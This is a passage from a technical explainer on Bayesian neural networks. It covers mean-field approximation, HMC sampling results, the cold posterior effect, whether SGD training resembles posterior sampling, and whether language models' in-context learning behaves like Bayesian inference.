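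The factor grows with the number of correlated inputs. With 10,000 identical inputs, scaled so that the prior variance of a prediction is 1, the exact variance after 100 examples is 0.01, while the mean-field variance is 0.99, almost unchanged from the prior. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for networks with an odd activation function, such as tanh. With Gaussian noise and a fixed data set, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as the width grows. In the paper's experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, networks wider than about 1,000 units had a mean prediction within roughly 0.01 of the prior's.

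This result doesn't contradict the contraction theorems, because Coker and colleagues hold the data fixed as the width grows, while the theorems assume growing data and a suitably chosen prior. The result also doesn't hold for ReLU networks, and its explicit bounds are too loose to apply at ordinary widths. But an engineer with a very wide network and a fixed data set may be closer to Coker and colleagues' setting than to that of the theorems.

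The theorems also concern the best member of the family, while in practice an optimizer may stop at a worse one. Many people train most of the network in the ordinary way and put a distribution only on the last layer. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem assumes an exact posterior for a model specified in advance, whereas in these networks the features entering the last layer are learned from the same data.

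### Sampling at any cost

The alternative is to draw weights from the posterior itself. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower. The algorithm repeatedly gives the particle a random push, follows it for a while and records its position. An accept-or-reject step corrects for simulation errors. As the number of steps goes to infinity, the distribution of recorded positions converges to the exact posterior. Versions that need less computation, such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), use a small batch of data at each step and skip the correction, which biases the draws.

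Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Their main experiment used the ResNet-20 network and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each draw took 70,248 steps, and each step used all 40,960 training images. In total, this required more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

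| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same answer as HMC, clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC, one run | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| SGD, one network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

The last entry in the first row compares one HMC run with two others. On clean images, averaging over the posterior beat ordinary training by six percentage points and the ensemble by one. HMC also had the best accuracy and log loss on CIFAR-100 and on IMDB film reviews, where Izmailov and colleagues used a different network.

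Nobody can be certain that these are posterior draws, because the particle may have missed a region that holds most of the probability. The runs agreed well on predictions. On CIFAR-10, a standard convergence check found no sign of a problem for about 91% of the predicted probabilities. Some weights differed greatly between runs, but this is less worrying than it sounds because the data determine the function, not the weights.

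The ranking changes when noise, blur, fog or similar effects corrupt the test images. HMC then ranks last, level with a single SGD network. On images pixelated at the highest intensity, HMC's accuracy is 44%, compared with 69% for ordinary training.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace this to weights that the training data do not affect. In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with intensity zero. Their weights have no effect on the likelihood, so if the prior makes these weights independent of the rest, their posterior equals their prior at every sample size. A posterior draw therefore gives them random values. If a corruption brightens 100 such pixels to 0.5 and the prior standard deviation is 0.1, the total input to each hidden unit shifts by a random amount with standard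 deviation 0.5. Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which drives these weights to zero, so the pixels do not affect the network's output. On images corrupted with fog, one Bayesian network for MNIST did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

The same happens whenever a weighted sum of inputs is always zero in training, not only for images with black corners. This is consistent with the contraction theorems, because their distances give no weight to inputs that never occur in training. Izmailov and colleagues improved robustness with a prior that has low variance in the directions that the training data don't constrain. The methods in the table that need less computation are less affected, so good results on corrupted images may be a sign of a poor approximation to the posterior.

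### Cold posteriors

Many people who use Bayesian networks also change the posterior on purpose. A posterior at *temperature* T is proportional to

(likelihood × prior)^(1/T)

Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1, and a *cold* posterior has T below 1. After seven heads in ten flips, the skeptic's posterior for the coin has mean 0.42 and standard deviation 0.11. At T = 0.1, the calculation counts every flip and the prior ten times, so the mean is 0.41 and the standard deviation is only 0.04. Fractional posteriors, which several of the network theorems depend on, instead count each observation less than once.

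Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that cooling the posterior to a temperature T below 1 improves predictions substantially. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy and log loss were much better at temperatures below 0.1 than at T = 1, and they stayed better down to 0.0001. At T = 1, the averaged forecast was worse than that of a single network trained by SGD. For IMDB reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

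If the model and prior were right and the calculation exact, no other temperature could do better on average, as we proved in an earlier section. So at least one of these three assumptions must be false, and researchers have blamed each of them.

Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their standard normal prior and found that each network typically assigned most images to the same few classes. This is an implausible assumption about photographs, but changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect, in which artificially sharpening the posterior improves predictions. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues later used heavier-tailed priors to weaken the effect in some networks.

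Engineers usually train on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image, a practice called data augmentation, and Wenzel and colleagues did so on CIFAR-10. If the copies carry extra information, a likelihood that counts each image once gives the data too little weight, and cooling compensates. When Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code without augmentation, cooling no longer helped. However, Seth Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that cooling can still help even when the likelihood treats augmentation properly.

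Laurence Aitchison observed that curators of image datasets tend to keep only images whose labels are clear. Suppose an image is kept only if five labellers independently agree on its label. If each would choose "cat" with probability p, all five do so with probability p⁵. The correct likelihood is then the usual one raised to the fifth power, which resembles a temperature of 0.2.

Lorenzo Noci and colleagues tested these three explanations separately in 2021. They found that each proposed cause could produce the effect alone but none was necessary, and that the effect did not appear in a real curated data set. They therefore did not expect a simple fix.

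None of these accounts easily explains the IMDB result. Wenzel and colleagues used no augmentation for it, so augmentation cannot be the cause. Yet in their HMC experiments with the same network, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried, from 0.03 to 10. The two groups used different samplers and prior variances, either of which could explain the discrepancy.

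Work from 2026 attributes more of the cold posterior effect to approximation. In the two-input regression above, a temperature of 0.50 corrects the mean-field variance at (1, 1), and with 10,000 identical inputs the temperature needed is 0.01. Odgers and colleagues thus obtain a cold posterior effect with a correct prior, a correct likelihood and no augmentation. Cooling brings the approximation closer to the exact posterior on familiar inputs. At (1, −1), however, the variance is already too small, so a warm posterior does better.

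*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximation methods, four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The prior family made little difference, but the approximation method made a large one. Mean-field posteriors needed temperatures far below 1, while methods that train several networks and push them apart depended much less on temperature. Cheng and colleagues tuned each method only lightly and kept the priors' scales fixed, so better-designed priors could still matter.

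This does not settle the original dispute, because Wenzel and colleagues sampled their posteriors rather than using mean-field approximations. The effect is also not limited to image classifiers. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors performed better for agents that learn simple video games by trial and error. The most defensible reading is that a low best temperature has several causes, so it does not by itself show that Bayes' rule fails for networks.

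The effect of temperature suggests that the posterior has not yet concentrated. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves, for models that meet its regularity conditions, that temperature hardly affects predictions once there are enough data, because every posterior in a fixed range of temperatures has concentrated near the same model. When temperature still has a large effect on a network trained on 50,000 images, an asymptotic theorem is a poor guide to that network's error. A PAC-Bayes bound applies at any temperature, since its posterior can be any distribution. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) finds that, for a simple normal approximation to the posterior, such a bound correlates with performance on new data.

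### Is a trained network a draw from the posterior?

Most networks come from a single run of SGD. If the resulting weights were a random draw from a contracting posterior, the theorems would still be useful, because a posterior with nearly all its mass near P0 produces a draw near P0 with high probability.

There is some evidence that training a network with SGD approximates drawing from a posterior. Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei showed in 2017 that SGD with a constant step size keeps moving around a minimum, and that its positions approximate posterior draws if the step size is tuned correctly. This requires a roughly bowl-shaped minimum, and engineers normally shrink the step size so that the weights settle. In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues compared functions instead of weights. On small classification tasks, they found a strong correlation between their estimates of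 how often SGD arrives at a function and of that function's posterior probability, though the latter relied on a Gaussian process approximation. Bobby He and colleagues proved that a modified form of training gives posterior draws for extremely wide networks, but the modification adds a random function that ordinary training lacks.

Trained weights are clearly not typical draws from the posterior. Training seeks a peak of the posterior density, and in many dimensions almost no probability lies near the peak. For a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, a typical draw is about 10 units from the centre, and the density at that distance is e^(−50) times its peak value. Ordinary training sets the weights for the black corner pixels near zero, but a posterior draw does not. The difference also affects predictions. When Izmailov and colleagues added strong noise to handwritten digits,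 an SGD network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single HMC draw only about 20%.

The low agreement between one SGD network and HMC in the table is weaker evidence than it appears, because a single posterior draw would also disagree with the posterior average. The ensemble is a fairer test, because if its 50 networks were independent posterior draws, their average should be almost as close to an HMC run as another HMC run is. The average total variation distance from an HMC run's forecasts was 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.074 for another HMC run. On corrupted images, the distances were 0.220 and 0.133. So SGD favours many of the functions that the posterior favours, but in different proportions, and a contraction theorem for the posterior does not transfer to the trained network.

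### Language models as Bayesian forecasters

A language model's predictions improve as its prompt includes more examples, even though its weights stay fixed. This is called *in-context learning*. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that it amounts to Bayesian inference about which hidden concept produced the prompt.

Suppose, for example, that someone trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on many sequences of coin flips, drawing a new bias for each sequence from a uniform distribution. The posterior predictive distribution minimizes the training loss, which is log loss on the next flip, on average. An ideal transformer would therefore forecast heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips, though its weights needn't contain anything that looks like a posterior. If a real transformer's average loss exceeds the ideal by 0.01 nats per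 flip, then by Pinsker's inequality the root-mean-square difference between its forecasts and the Bayesian ones is at most about 0.07.

That closeness is an average over the training tasks. If the training coins' biases were drawn from the skeptic's prior, coins with a bias of 0.65 or more would be so rare that the transformer could forecast them badly with almost no increase in its average training loss.

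Prior-data fitted networks, which Kobialka and colleagues studied, are trained in this way. In 2023 Thomas Nagler asked what happens when such a network receives a real data set larger than any in its training. As the data set grows, the random part of the network's error vanishes if each example's influence on the forecast shrinks, which the usual transformer design ensures. The systematic part vanishes only if the forecast comes to depend on examples close to the new input, which the design does not ensure. More data can therefore improve the forecast without making it converge to the truth.

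In a 2025 finite-sample analysis, Tomoya Wakayama and Taiji Suzuki split the error into a *Bayes gap*, the distance between the trained transformer and the ideal Bayesian forecaster, and a part that even the ideal forecaster cannot avoid. For a simplified transformer that attends equally to all examples, they bound the gap in terms of the number and length of the training prompts. They also show that uncertainty about which type of task a prompt contains vanishes exponentially fast as examples accumulate. The result concerns prompts whose tasks come from the training distribution.

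Experiments agree with the theory when researchers control the training distribution. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), Reuter and colleagues trained transformers on simulated regression and clustering problems and compared their output with long sampling runs. The transformers often matched the sampled posteriors and stayed close under some shifts between training and test data. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) and *Learning Source Structure* (2026) also use artificial tasks with a known answer. For natural language, nobody knows the true posterior, so a good forecast could equally come from a learned rule of thumb as from Bayesian inference.

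In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested whether language models predict as a Bayesian would, using a method that doesn't require knowing the posterior. A Bayesian who thinks the order of coin flips is irrelevant expects the next flip to leave their forecast unchanged on average. With a uniform prior and seven heads in ten flips, the forecast probability of heads is 0.667. Another head would raise it to 0.692 and a tail would lower it to 0.615, and the probability-weighted average of these is again 0.667. Falck and colleagues gave several language models simple sequences of this kind, let them generate continuations, and found that their forecasts drifted systematically. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires.

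The test rules out Bayesian inference about a coin with a fixed, unknown bias, but not every prior. Any model that gives probabilities for the next word defines a distribution over whole texts, and a Bayesian whose prior allows the coin's bias to change over time could drift too. But Ghosal and colleagues assume independent draws from one distribution, and such a forecaster does not treat the examples in a prompt that way.

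Language models break other assumptions of the contraction theorems. Their implicit prior comes from the training text and the design of the network, and nobody can write it down, so its probability near the truth can't be checked. Prompts have a maximum length, so n cannot tend to infinity, and the gap between the network's forecasts and the Bayesian ones need not shrink as the prompt grows. Companies also train most models further to get high ratings or solve problems, often with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The optimal model under this penalty gives each text a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, but a reward replaces the log-likelihood, so the model moves towards texts that have high rewards, whether or not they are probable under P0.
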